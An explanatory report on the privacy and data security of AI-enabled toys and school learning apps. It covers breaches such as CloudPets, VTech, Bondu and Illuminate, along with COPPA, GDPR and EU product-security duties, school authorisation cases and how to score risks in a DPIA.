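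The Mozilla Foundation (2025) hired the security firm 7ASecurity to test ten connected toys, including the conversational robot Miko Mini, and the firm found "widespread security and privacy weaknesses". Axios' *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says* (2025) reports that attackers could take over a toy's speaker and talk to the child if the family's wifi was insecure. Mozilla chose the toys for their popularity and included smartwatches and a puzzle cube, so the results do not show how common such flaws are in AI toys.

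Families can put a toy on a separate guest network. The Mozilla Foundation also advises them to replace default passwords and turn on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. Many families will not take these steps. In the University of Basel's *How smart toys spy on kids*, researcher Julika Feldbusch warns of a "two-tier society" in which children's privacy depends on how well informed their parents are. The bear's maker should therefore assume that the home network is unsafe. The bear should ignore commands from other devices on the network and install only updates digitally signed by the maker.

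### The companion app and its trackers

Apitor's app sent children's locations to an outside company through embedded code, and similar code is common in toy apps. In 2026 the news site Cybernews examined the Android companion apps of ten AI and robotic toys: Loona, Dash & Dot, Sphero, mBlock, Miko, Eilik, Lego Education Spike, Ozobot Evo, Petoi and AIBI Pocket. TechRadar's *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* reports these results:

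| What Cybernews looked for | Apps out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Permission for precise location | 10 |
| Permission to scan for Bluetooth devices | 8 |
| Permission to use the microphone | 6 |
| Permission to use the camera | 5 |
| At least one third-party tracker | 7 |
| Advertising and profiling trackers | 2 |
| A location tracker | 1 (Loona) |

Most of the trackers reported crashes or measured how people used the app. As with Apitor, the apps may need the location permission only to find the toy over Bluetooth. Several of the products are coding robots that do not hold open-ended conversations. TechRadar gives little detail about the method and does not describe any test of what the apps transmitted. Finding a tracker's code in an app shows that the app could send data to another company, but proving that it does requires recording the app's network traffic.

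Larger studies of Android apps suggest that the problem is real. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, summarises several of them. Kollnig and colleagues found that 71.3% of 1,297 apps contacted trackers at launch, but only 9.9% asked for consent. A study of 7,377 child-directed apps found inaccurate app store descriptions of data use and persistent problems with third-party code.

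The bear's maker should leave advertising code out of the parent app and keep crash reporting off until the parent has made a choice. Its testers should then open the app on a new phone, touch nothing and record every server the app contacts. They should use more than one method. Bouvet first routed the phone's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary computer that can display it, and missed uploads that were probably recordings of its testers talking to the toys. It saw them only after connecting the phone to a wifi hotspot it controlled.

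### The parent website and the staff console

In January 2026 the security researcher Joseph Thacker reported in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that he and a colleague had signed in to a Bondu website with their own Google accounts and found that it was the administration console for the company's AI plush toy. The console contained transcripts of every conversation children had had with the toy, along with the children's names and birth dates, the names of relatives, and the goals parents had set. It could also restart toys and change their software. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) puts the number of chats at about 50,000.

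The login checked that a visitor had a Google account but not that the visitor worked for Bondu. Bondu's server would also send a child's profile to anyone who gave the right identification number, without checking whether that person was the child's parent. A company can prevent both flaws by checking, on every request, whether the account is allowed to see the record. It should also limit the console to named employees who sign in with a second factor, and show each of them only what their job requires. At Bondu the whole team shared customer support, so everyone had access to everything. The controls for changing a toy's software should be in a separate system, because an intruder could use them to alter what thousands of toys do.

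Bondu responded quickly once its chief executive knew about the flaws. The researchers emailed its support team at 4:43 pm on a Saturday, messaged the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later and sent him a full report at 6:44 pm. Bondu took the console offline ten minutes later and fixed the other flaws by the next day. It had already made some good decisions, such as deleting audio automatically and providing no way to listen through a toy's microphone. According to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, Bondu says it found no evidence of misuse beyond the researchers' own access. Families cannot verify this, because only the company can read its access logs.

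Parents' accounts can also be a weak point. CloudPets were soft toys that exchanged voice messages with a parent's phone. In *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed*, the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that the app accepted a single letter as a password and that a tutorial showed a user choosing "qwe". CloudPets stored passwords in a scrambled form that is slow to crack, but this gives little protection to passwords that an attacker would guess first. Makers should reject short and common passwords and limit repeated login attempts.

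### The cloud database

CloudPets also left its customer database on the open internet without a password. Hunt found evidence of 821,296 user accounts and 2,182,337 voice recordings. The recordings were stored in Amazon's cloud, and the database held their addresses. Anyone with an address could download the file without logging in.

At least two people tried to warn the company, making four attempts between 30 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, including an email to the published support address, which bounced, and a message to the hosting provider. On 7 January an intruder deleted the data and apparently left a ransom demand. Further demands appeared the next day, and the databases remained publicly accessible until about 13 January. Hunt found no sign that the company had told parents before he and a journalist made the leak public in late February. The company's owner, Spiral Toys, denied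 that anyone had stolen voice recordings and said it never received the warnings, although Hunt points to one in its support system.

A password and a firewall would have stopped the original leak. Download links that expire after a few minutes would have protected the recordings even after the addresses leaked. The databases were labelled "test" and "staging", which are terms for copies used to try out software, yet they contained real families' details. Developers should use made-up data in these copies instead.

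About a year earlier, VTech, a Hong Kong maker of electronic learning toys, had suffered a larger data breach. About 2.25 million parents had registered nearly 3 million children on its Learning Lodge platform, which offered games and Kid Connect, an app for exchanging messages and photos. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Connected toy manufacturer improves safeguards to adequately protect children's information* (2018) describes the November 2015 breach. The intruder got in through SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an outsider send commands to a database through a website. He found working passwords in a test system, moved from there to the live system and copied customer data. VTech did not detect the breach until a journalist contacted the company.

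Regular testing would have found the flaw in VTech's systems. Separating the test system from the live one would have contained the intruder, and an alert for large outgoing transfers could have revealed the theft. VTech had encrypted children's photos and recordings, but encryption protects stored conversations only if the decryption keys are kept elsewhere, and the FTC (2018) points out that the intruder reached a database containing the keys.

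The intruder apparently wanted to draw attention to VTech's poor security, and police recovered the data after arresting him. The Canadian regulator concluded that the company had broken the law but had since fixed the problems through measures including regular testing, fewer administrators and monitoring of outgoing traffic.

### Suppliers

Part of a toy's data sits on other companies' computers. The intruder who breached VTech first broke into a server that a hosting company ran for VTech. The CloudPets database shared a server with the live service, at a web address belonging to mReady, a Romanian company. When responsibility is split like this, a warning can reach the host or the developer without reaching anyone who will act on it.

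A maker may describe its suppliers incorrectly. The user agreements for Cayla and i-Que named Nuance as the speech supplier for Apple users, and IVONA or Google for Android users. Bouvet found that both the Apple and Android versions of the apps uploaded what seemed to be recordings to an internet address in Burlington, Massachusetts, where Nuance has its head office. This evidence is circumstantial, but the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Connected toys violate European consumer law* also lists Nuance as receiving voice data from the two apps.

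The bear's maker can send each supplier less data to reduce the damage that supplier could do. It has to include the child's friend Ella in what it sends the language model, but it can leave out the child's surname, birth date and account number. The contract should require each supplier to report a breach within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, to a contact who is available at weekends.

### Security duties under COPPA and the GDPR

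VTech paid $650,000 in January 2018 to settle the FTC's first children's privacy case involving connected toys. That was about a dollar for each of the 638,000 children's accounts on Kid Connect. COPPA already required "reasonable procedures" to protect children's data, and the complaint shows what the FTC expected them to include. According to Loeb & Loeb (2018), VTech failed, among other things, to protect its live website from its test environment, to monitor its network for intruders or data leaving it, and to train staff. The FTC also accused VTech of deception because its privacy policy promised to encrypt most of what users submitted through Learning Lodge and another platform, but the company had encrypted none of it. The settlement requires a comprehensive security programme with independent audits for 20 years.

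Since the 2025 amendments, COPPA has required every operator to have a written security programme for children's data. The operator must:

- name one or more employees to coordinate it
- assess the risks at least once a year
- put safeguards in place to control those risks
- test and monitor the safeguards regularly
- review and update the programme at least once a year

The programme should suit the sensitivity of the data and the size of the business. A general company programme is enough if it covers children's data and meets these requirements. Before sharing children's information with another company, the operator must take reasonable steps to establish that the recipient can keep it secure, and must obtain written assurances. The bear's maker should therefore ask the model provider for evidence of its security, such as a recent independent audit, as well as written assurances.

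Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the available technology and its cost. It mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. Article 25 requires data protection to be part of the design. CMS suggests that for the Cayla doll this meant a password, encrypted data, a shorter Bluetooth range and a switch to disconnect it. A regulator can also cite the security principle in Article 5, and breaching that principle carries the higher of the GDPR's two maximum fines.

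Article 33 requires the controller to report a breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Only breaches that are unlikely to put people at risk are exempt. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, unless, for example, encryption makes the stolen data unreadable. VTech could not have used that exception for its photos and recordings, because the intruder could access the encryption keys. The UK GDPR has the same rules.

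Regulators enforce the duty to tell people about a data breach. In January 2026 the CNIL (2026) fined a mobile phone operator €27 million for failures that included weak security and failing to meet this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but the 72-hour deadline applies until a new law takes effect.

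### Product security laws in the EU and the UK

Data protection law applies to whoever controls the data, so it may not cover a company that only builds toys. Product security laws place duties on manufacturers, importers and retailers.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for a connected toy |
|---|---|---|
| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords; a published contact for reporting flaws; a stated minimum period for security updates |
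| EU Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity requirements | 1 August 2025 | Safeguards for personal data in toys that use radio, including Bluetooth; protection of networks if the toy connects to the internet |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | Reports of actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, starting within 24 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Secure design and default settings; no known exploitable flaws at sale; security updates, normally for at least five years |

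The UK Act would have helped the people who tried to warn CloudPets, since it requires manufacturers to publish a working contact and acknowledge reports. It would have done less about Cayla, because the password rule exempts PINs used for Bluetooth pairing and does not require a toy to have a pairing code. The EU's radio rules are broader, and a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a doll open to any phone in range has adequate safeguards for personal data.

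The Cyber Resilience Act covers both a product and the online services it needs to work. It lists internet-connected toys that speak, film or track location as "important" products, which must undergo stricter assessment. The reporting duties also cover toys already on the market, so they apply to every example bear in Ireland and Germany today. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

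The US has no equivalent federal law. California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features since 2020.

### A breach at the example bear, hour by hour

Suppose an American company with no office in Europe makes the bear, and 40,000 children use it. On a Saturday morning, a security researcher emails the company to say that she could open the staff console with an ordinary account. Times are given in Irish and British local time.

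| Time | What the maker knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 09:00 | The email includes part of a real transcript | Start the 72-hour clock under the GDPR and the UK GDPR |
| Saturday 10:00 | An engineer has confirmed the flaw | Close the console, end all open sessions and save the access logs |
| Saturday 13:00 | An unknown account opened the records of 3,000 children | Start the clocks under the Cyber Resilience Act; ask suppliers to check their own logs |
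| Sunday 13:00 | The flaw is fixed, but the intruder's identity is unknown | Have sent the early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Sunday 18:00 | The records include names, birth dates and remarks about health | Tell the parents |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The cause and approximate numbers are clear | Have reported to the ICO and the Irish and German authorities |
| Tuesday 13:00 | The investigation continues | Have sent the fuller notification under the Cyber Resilience Act |
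| Two weeks after the fix | The investigation is complete | Have sent the final report on the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act |

The first deadline is 72 hours, including the weekend. It runs from Saturday morning because European regulators consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that someone has compromised personal data. The maker could briefly investigate a vague tip before the 72 hours began, but a real transcript is clear evidence. If the maker does not know everything by Tuesday, it should report what it has and send the rest later.

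The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited flaws applies only when someone malicious has used one. The researcher acted in good faith, so the Act's reporting period starts four hours later, when the maker learns of the unknown account. The maker could argue that a staff console is not part of the toy, but that would be risky if the console can read the bear's conversations and change its software. The maker submits one report through the EU's reporting platform, which passes it to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

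Reporting under the GDPR takes more work. A company with a main office in the EU can usually deal with one lead authority, but this maker has only a representative there, so it has to notify the authority in each member state where affected children live. Germany has a separate authority for each federal state. Before any breach occurs, the maker should ask its representative which of them will expect a report.

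The maker has no fixed deadline in hours for telling parents, but waiting until Tuesday would be hard to defend because the risk is high. A stranger who knows a six-year-old's name, her friend's name and what upsets her could use those details to win her trust. The message to parents should explain in plain English or German what happened, what the intruder saw, what the maker has done and whom to contact. It should also warn them to be suspicious of anyone who seems to know private details about their child. If the access logs go back only 30 days and the console had been open since spring, the maker cannot rule out earlier intruders and should write to all 40,000 families.

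COPPA has no breach notification rule, so the duty to tell American parents comes from state law. Every state has such a law, and some set short deadlines, such as the 30 days California has allowed since January 2026. Most of these laws apply only to listed combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number or a username with its password. Some include health information, but a transcript about a quarrel at school may fall outside all of them. The maker should still write to American parents on the same Sunday, because they can't protect their children from the effects of a breach they don't know about, and they may otherwise first learn of it from the news.

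## Using AI learning products in schools

When a family buys the example maths app, a parent opens the account and can decide against using the app, but when a school assigns it, a teacher may create 30 accounts before any parent has heard of it. A child who doesn't use the app at school misses part of the lesson. An American school can sometimes consent on the parents' behalf, whereas a European public school usually does not rely on consent.

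### When an American school may consent for parents

COPPA does not explicitly mention schools, as K-12 Dive notes. The idea that a school can consent comes from the explanation the FTC published with the original Rule in 1999. Some commenters worried that lessons would suffer if one or two parents did not consent. The FTC answered that the Rule did not stop schools from passing requests on to parents or acting as the parents' agent. If an operator tells a school how it handles children's data and the school authorises the collection, the operator may presume the school has the parents' consent.

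The FTC limits this presumption to data that the operator collects for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. With a school's authorisation, the maker of the maths app can collect a ten-year-old's answers, update her learner model and show the results to her teacher. If it also wants to use her weak spots to sell revision courses, it must get her parents' consent. The FTC recommends that the school or district, rather than an individual teacher, decide whether to authorise the collection.

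In May 2022 the FTC issued a policy statement on education technology, which put the responsibility for compliance on businesses rather than on schools or parents. It warned suppliers that they may not:

- make a pupil hand over more data than an activity reasonably needs
- use data collected with a school's authorisation for anything except the service the school requested
- keep data because it might be useful one day
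- leave data without reasonable security, even if no breach has occurred

In January 2024 the FTC proposed adding school authorisation to the Rule as an exception to parental consent. A supplier would have needed a written agreement with the school, and the school would have taken over the parents' rights to review and delete the data. The supplier would have been allowed to use pupils' data to improve the product the school had chosen, but not for advertising.

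The FTC left the exception out of its 2025 amendments to avoid a possible conflict with changes the Department of Education was planning to its regulations under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records. FERPA applies to schools that receive federal education funding and covers pupils of every age, including the maths app's 13- and 14-year-olds. A school normally needs a parent's written consent to disclose a pupil's records. It may share them without consent with a contractor doing work that school staff would otherwise do, as long as the school directly controls how the contractor uses the records.

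The Department of Education has delayed its proposal for changes to the definition of an education record and to disclosures to outside suppliers. EDUCAUSE's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025) gave a target of January 2026, and Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) later gave September 2026. The department does not appear to have published a proposal as of early December 2026, so school authorisation still rests on FTC guidance, which the FTC says it will continue to follow when it enforces COPPA.

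Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) says states are filling the gap Congress has left in children's privacy law. Some states have rules specifically for schools. Since 2016, for example, California has banned targeted advertising based on pupils' data from school services. *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training* (Willis, 2026) reports that New Mexico's proposed rule on student data would not apply to existing supplier contracts. A district with a long contract should therefore not wait for a new state rule to fix its terms.

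### The Edmodo case

Edmodo ran virtual classrooms where teachers shared materials, set quizzes and exchanged messages with pupils. Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used the platform in 2020. Schools could buy a subscription, but any teacher could sign up for the free version without a contract, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023).

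Edmodo left it to schools and teachers to authorise the collection of pupils' data or to get consent from parents. It told them in its terms of service that they were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA, which the FTC said was false. Teachers who signed up for the free version saw a line of small print with links to the terms and the privacy policy, but did not have to open either. The government said this was not a direct notice, partly because the documents also covered unrelated matters such as intellectual property. Schools that paid for a subscription received no direct notice either. Schools and teachers therefore lacked the information they needed to consent on parents' behalf or to get consent from parents.

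Edmodo's advertising would have been a problem even with a proper notice. The Department of Justice's *Permanent Injunction Imposed On Online Education Platform Company Edmodo, LLC* calls the adverts targeted, but the complaint describes them as contextual. Edmodo could not use COPPA's exception for contextual adverts because it also collected names and email addresses. The government also treated even contextual advertising as a commercial purpose that a school cannot authorise. The maker of the maths app should therefore leave adverts out of its school edition.

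Edmodo also kept data indefinitely. In March 2020 it held information from about 36 million student accounts, of which only one million were active.

Edmodo stopped operating in the US during the investigation. It settled in 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the court suspended its $6 million penalty because it could not pay. The government also accused a company for the first time of treating schools unfairly under the FTC Act, by shifting its COPPA duties onto them. The order, which the parties submitted with the Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), bans Edmodo from using schools as go-betweens to obtain parents' consent. Edmodo may rely on a school's own authorisation only if it has a written agreement that:

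- limits the use of pupils' data to educational purposes
- describes all the data Edmodo collects and how it will use and disclose them
- links to Edmodo's online notice and recommends that the school post it on its website
- records the name and title of a school employee who confirms having authority to agree
- gives the school direct control, meaning that it can review a child's data, stop further use and order deletion

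Edmodo must also delete a school's data within a year of the contract ending, unless the school asks for a different period.

School superintendents complained about the wording of the FTC's order against Edmodo, according to AASA's *FTC Decision in EdModo Case Won't Impact District Operations*. The order defines a school as an individual institution, so they feared suppliers would think that a district could no longer authorise a product for all its schools. But the order binds only Edmodo, and the FTC's general guidance refers to districts.

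### The Illuminate Education case

A supplier's poor security can expose pupils' data even if the school has authorised a suitable product. Illuminate Education sold software that schools used to track attendance, grades and pupils' support needs. In December 2021 an intruder entered its databases with the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The intruder accessed the data of 10.1 million students, including birth dates, school records and health information.

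The FTC brought its case in December 2025, alleging that a contractor had warned Illuminate about security weaknesses in January 2020 and that the company had stored student data in plain text until at least January 2022. Illuminate had promised schools that it protected the data well. It then waited nearly two years to tell some districts about the breach, which affected more than 380,000 of their students.

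The FTC used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices instead of COPPA, so its case against Illuminate covers teenagers as well as younger children. The FTC imposed no fine, but Illuminate had agreed a month earlier to pay $5.1 million to California, Connecticut and New York. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) reports that the FTC's June 2026 order requires the company to delete unnecessary data, limit how long it keeps the rest and strengthen its security programme.

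Districts could have asked how soon after employees left Illuminate closed their accounts, and required proof in the contract, because a product demonstration would not have revealed these faults.

### Whether a school's agreement binds parents

IXL Learning sells personalised learning software to schools. Three mothers in Kansas sued the company in 2024, alleging in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* that it had collected and made money from the data of millions of children without parental consent. They relied on the federal wiretapping law and state laws, since families cannot sue under COPPA. IXL asked the court to send the dispute to private arbitration. The school districts had accepted an arbitration clause in IXL's terms of service, and IXL argued that COPPA made the districts the parents' agents.

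The FTC (2024) filed a brief disputing this argument, and another when IXL appealed. The second, *Brief for Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission in Support of Appellees* (2025), argues that COPPA regulates how companies handle children's data and does not bind parents to contracts between schools and suppliers. The FTC also argues that even if COPPA made a school the parents' agent, the school could act for them only in receiving notice and giving consent. The FTC took no position on state law.

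The trial judge, Rita Lin, rejected IXL's argument in November 2024, finding no support for it in COPPA or the general law of agency, K-12 Dive reports. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 13 April 2026 in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* IXL had relied on a sentence in its terms in which schools promised that they had authority to consent for parents. The court said that, under California law, a supposed agent's own statement cannot prove its authority, and that the sentence covered only data collection.

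IXL won on another point. In California, a person who voluntarily accepts the benefit of a contract can become bound by its terms, and the mothers' complaint indicated that their children still used the software. Judge Lin had thought this use was not voluntary because Kansas makes children attend school. The Ninth Circuit held that the mothers must prove it was involuntary. It pointed out that Kansas does not require children to use IXL, and that drivers are bound by insurance contracts even though the law makes them buy insurance. The comparison with drivers is weak, since a driver can choose another insurer while a pupil normally uses whatever the teacher assigns. The court sent the case back to establish what each mother knew about the terms and whether her child's continued use was voluntary. The decision is not binding precedent.

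A parent who dislikes an app's terms should object in writing and ask for an alternative assignment, because silence could later count as acceptance. The school can prevent the problem by removing any clause meant to bind families.

The case also shows that school authorisation has little legal support. In the Edmodo complaint, the government said the 1999 explanation allowed schools to consent as the parents' agents. By 2025 the FTC was arguing that the Rule did not address the subject. The Ninth Circuit called the Rule's list of exceptions to parental consent exhaustive, and that list does not mention schools. The FTC still accepts school authorisation, so a supplier that follows its guidance has little reason to fear an FTC case, but it has less protection against parents who sue under another law. The maker of the maths app should give schools a notice to send home and ask them to record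 any objections.

### Why European public schools rely on their public task

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given. Under Recital 43, this is unlikely when a public authority, such as a state school, asks for consent, because it has more power than the parents. Parents may agree to a maths app because they don't want to annoy the teacher or have their child be the only one left out. If they withdrew consent, the school would have to stop using data that it may need to teach and assess the child.

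Under the GDPR, a public school normally relies on the lawful basis for tasks in the public interest. EU or national law must establish the task, as the school laws of Germany's federal states do, and the school must need the data to carry it out. Practising fractions is part of teaching maths, so a school could justify collecting pupils' answers and using them to choose exercises, but it would struggle to justify collecting a child's location. Using information about a disability also requires an exception under Article 9, usually one based on national law. Parents do not have to sign a consent form, but they can object under Article 21.

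A school's public task can be the lawful basis for processing pupils' data, and it also covers a supplier that only follows the school's instructions. A supplier that uses pupils' answers to develop a product for other customers becomes a controller, and the school needs a lawful basis for giving it the data. The school's task of teaching does not cover developing a supplier's product, and Article 6 of the GDPR bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks. Even if the supplier has a legitimate interest of its own, that does not entitle the school to disclose the data.

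### Denmark's decisions on Google in schools

Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, applied this reasoning to the Chromebooks and Google Workspace software that many Danish schools use. The case began in Helsingør in 2019, when a father discovered that his son's school account came with a YouTube account that publicly showed the boy's full name.

In July 2022, shortly before schools returned from the summer holidays, the authority banned Helsingør from using the products to process pupils' data. It found that the municipality had not properly assessed the risks to pupils and that data could reach the US without adequate protection when Google provided technical support. In September the authority suspended the ban and gave the municipality time to correct the problems.

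The authority then looked at 53 municipalities together and decided in January 2024 that Danish school law let them share pupils' data with Google to provide the service, keep it secure and meet legal obligations. The law did not let them share data for Google to maintain and improve its education software, or to develop new features for its Chrome browser and operating system. The municipalities had until August to comply. The authority suggested that they could stop sharing the data for these purposes, Google could stop using them in this way, or parliament could pass a law allowing the sharing.

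The municipalities solved the problem through their contract with Google, and schools kept the laptops. In summer 2024 the municipalities reported that Google had agreed to process pupils' data only on their instructions, with narrow exceptions for legal obligations. The outcome shows that a large supplier may change its standard terms when many schools negotiate together, though one town is unlikely to achieve this alone.

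### Austria's decision on Microsoft 365 Education

Microsoft 365 Education gives schools email, documents and video calls. When a pupil asked Microsoft what data it held about them, the company referred the pupil to the school. The school could provide very little because it could not see most of what Microsoft did with the data. In 2024 the campaign group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on the pupil's behalf.

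The authority decided in October 2025 that Microsoft had violated the pupil's right of access. Microsoft had argued that its Irish subsidiary was responsible for the product, but the authority found that the US parent company made the important decisions. The authority ordered Microsoft to give the pupil full information and to explain what it meant by purposes such as "business modelling". It also found that the school had not given the pupil enough information. Microsoft replied that the product met all required data protection standards.

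In January 2026, the authority ruled on a related complaint from noyb, finding that Microsoft had placed tracking cookies on a pupil's device without consent. It gave the company four weeks to stop tracking the pupil.

A school that buys a standard product can be responsible for data uses it cannot see or control. Before signing a contract, the school should ask the supplier to answer a sample access request for an invented pupil. If the answer contains phrases the school could not explain to a parent, the school does not yet understand how the product uses pupils' data.

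### How a school can buy an AI tutor

A school that wants to buy the maths app could work in this order:

1. Purpose. Write down what the app is for, such as "fractions practice for ten-year-olds, with results for their teacher", before watching a sales demonstration. Any data that this purpose does not need should stay out of the product.
2. Roles. List every company that will receive pupils' data, including the AI model's provider, and every use each one will make of them. Separate the uses that the school has requested from those that benefit the supplier.
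3. Contract terms. Negotiate the clauses in the table below. Do not let teachers accept a free version's terms by clicking through them.
4. Risk assessment. In Europe, complete the DPIA before any pupil logs in. COPPA does not require one, but an American district that examined the same risks could have asked Illuminate better questions.
5. Settings. Use school-issued numbers instead of full names where possible, and turn off optional sharing and links to other services. Log in as an invented pupil to see what a child can reach, because Helsingør's pupils had YouTube accounts that their parents didn't know about.
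6. Information for families. Before the first lesson, send home one page that explains what the app collects, who receives it, how the teacher will use the estimates and whom to contact. American schools should also post the supplier's notice online.
7. An alternative for objectors. Offer work on the same topic that the teacher can mark, such as a printed exercise sheet, and do not lower a child's grade for using it.
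8. Deletion. When the contract ends, export any results the school must keep. Then have the supplier delete the rest, including copies held by its own suppliers, and confirm this in writing.

| Contract clause | Case that shows the need for it |
|---|---|
| The supplier uses pupils' data only for the school's educational purpose and shows no adverts | Edmodo |
| A named person with authority signs for the school, which can review and delete data | Edmodo |
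| The supplier does not use pupils' data to develop its own products | Helsingør |
| The supplier closes former employees' accounts, encrypts data and reports breaches within a fixed time | Illuminate |
| The supplier helps the school answer access requests in full and in plain language | Microsoft 365 Education |
| No term binds parents or pupils to arbitration | IXL |
| The supplier deletes all data within a fixed period after the contract ends | Edmodo |

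A small school may not have the staff or bargaining power to negotiate its own contract. It can use one that its district, municipality or a group of schools has already negotiated, but it still has to check the product's settings and inform its pupils' families.

A school may also want to let the supplier improve the app. An American supplier could argue that fixing badly worded questions is part of the service the school requested, although the FTC never adopted the 2024 text that would have confirmed this. Training a general AI model for other customers is much harder to call educational. Willis reports that New Mexico's proposal would allow some AI training, so American schools may soon face rules on this that vary by state.

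### Central approval and parents' objections

Suppliers and school leaders want one decision for a whole school or district because collecting consent from each family is slow and unreliable. Suppose each family in a class of 30 has a 95% chance of returning a signed form, independently of the others. The chance that the teacher gets all 30 forms is

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21.

If every parent had to consent individually, about four classes in five would have at least one pupil who could not use the app, often because a form had not been returned. In *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, PIPC cites a warning from AASA, the superintendents' association, that teachers might stop using such products if every parent had to opt in or could opt out. PIPC adds that individual consent would leave parents to evaluate complicated risks. A district can require a security audit before signing,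 whereas a parent can only accept or reject the product.

Parents object that central approval takes away their control at school, where their children have to be. A school might choose a product because it is free, or because teachers like it, without finding out how the supplier makes money. The mothers who sued IXL say that neither they nor their children agreed to what the company did with their data. A mistake also affects far more children when one company serves thousands of schools, as the Illuminate breach showed.

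These objections are strongest when the supplier uses data for its own benefit, and schools should not be able to approve such uses on a parent's behalf. They are weaker when an app only marks answers and chooses exercises, since schools have always recorded pupils' work without asking each parent. Even then, some families will have good reasons to refuse, such as hiding a child's whereabouts from a violent relative. If 2% of families object, nearly half of classes of 30 will include at least one child from those families, so teachers need an alternative ready.

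In *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, the law professor Eric Goldman proposes replacing individual parental consent with a statute that imposes strict minimum duties on suppliers. He thinks Congress would not pass it but some states might, and he wonders whether suppliers would accept the terms. Such a law would give schools more certainty than the FTC's guidance does. If it banned commercial uses of pupils' data and let families ask for alternative work, it would also save each district from having to negotiate the same protections.

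## Assessing a product before sale, and where sale is banned

The maker of the example bear has to settle most privacy questions before the bear goes on sale, because it cannot add a microphone switch to a plush toy that a family already owns. The GDPR and the UK GDPR require it to record its reasoning in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). California and New York have passed laws that will soon ban the sale of such toys, however good the assessment is.

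### When Article 35 requires a DPIA

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a DPIA before starting any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. It always requires one for large-scale use of special category data, such as health data. If 40,000 children talk to the bear, many will mention an illness, so the maker may well be using health data on a large scale.

The bear would need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) anyway. In 2017, EU regulators published nine criteria for identifying high-risk data processing and advised that meeting two normally means a DPIA is required. The bear meets at least three: sensitive data, vulnerable people and new technology. The ICO requires a DPIA for any online service offered directly to children, and for profiling them, so the maker of the example maths app needs one too. Reddit and MediaLab both lacked a DPIA covering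 children, which contributed to their fines.

The toy brand is responsible for the DPIA as the controller, and its suppliers must help. Where appropriate, the brand must ask the people affected, or their representatives, for their views. The bear's maker could lend prototypes to ten families for a week and find out whether six-year-olds understand what the microphone light means.

COPPA has no equivalent. Its yearly risk assessment covers only the security of children's data, not whether the operator should collect the data at all.

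### Describing the processing and testing whether it is necessary

A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. The easiest way to write the description is to follow one sentence from the child's mouth to its deletion. Part of the bear's might read:

> When a child holds the button, the bear sends her speech to our server in Virginia. Supplier A turns it into text, and both of us delete the recording within a minute. We send the text, her first name and any saved facts to supplier B, which returns a reply and keeps no log. Parents can read the text in the app for 30 days, after which we delete it.

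A tester can check each of these statements against the bear's network traffic, the supplier contracts and the deletion records, which isn't possible with a phrase such as "we use data to improve your child's experience".

To test necessity, the maker asks whether the bear could work with less of each item of data. Telling a story does not require the child's location, so the bear should not collect it. The maker should also record the alternatives it rejected. For example, recognising speech on a chip inside the bear would keep recordings in the home, but the chip might cost more and recognise small children's speech less accurately. The maker may reject this option for those reasons if it has test results to support them, and it should reconsider when better chips arrive.

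### Scoring three risks

A DPIA measures risks to children and families, and not the risk of a fine. The maker must consider how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, but the GDPR prescribes no scale. The bear's maker could rate both from 1 to 4 and multiply them:

- likelihood: 1 is remote, 2 possible, 3 likely and 4 almost certain
- severity: 1 is a brief annoyance, 2 a limited loss of privacy, 3 serious distress or unfair treatment, and 4 danger to the child

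It could treat a score of 12 or more as high, 6 to 9 as medium, and anything lower as low.

| Risk | Before | Measures | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads conversations through the staff console | 3 × 4 = 12 | Check permission on every request; require a second login factor; hire outside testers; delete transcripts after 30 days | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| The bear saves a misleading note about a child's health, and an adult acts on it | 4 × 3 = 12 | Keep memory off until a parent agrees; save only facts on harmless subjects, such as pets; let parents correct them | 2 × 2 = 4 |
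| The bear records a visiting child without her parents' consent | 4 × 2 = 8 | Add a hold-to-talk button and a guest mode that saves nothing | 3 × 2 = 6 |

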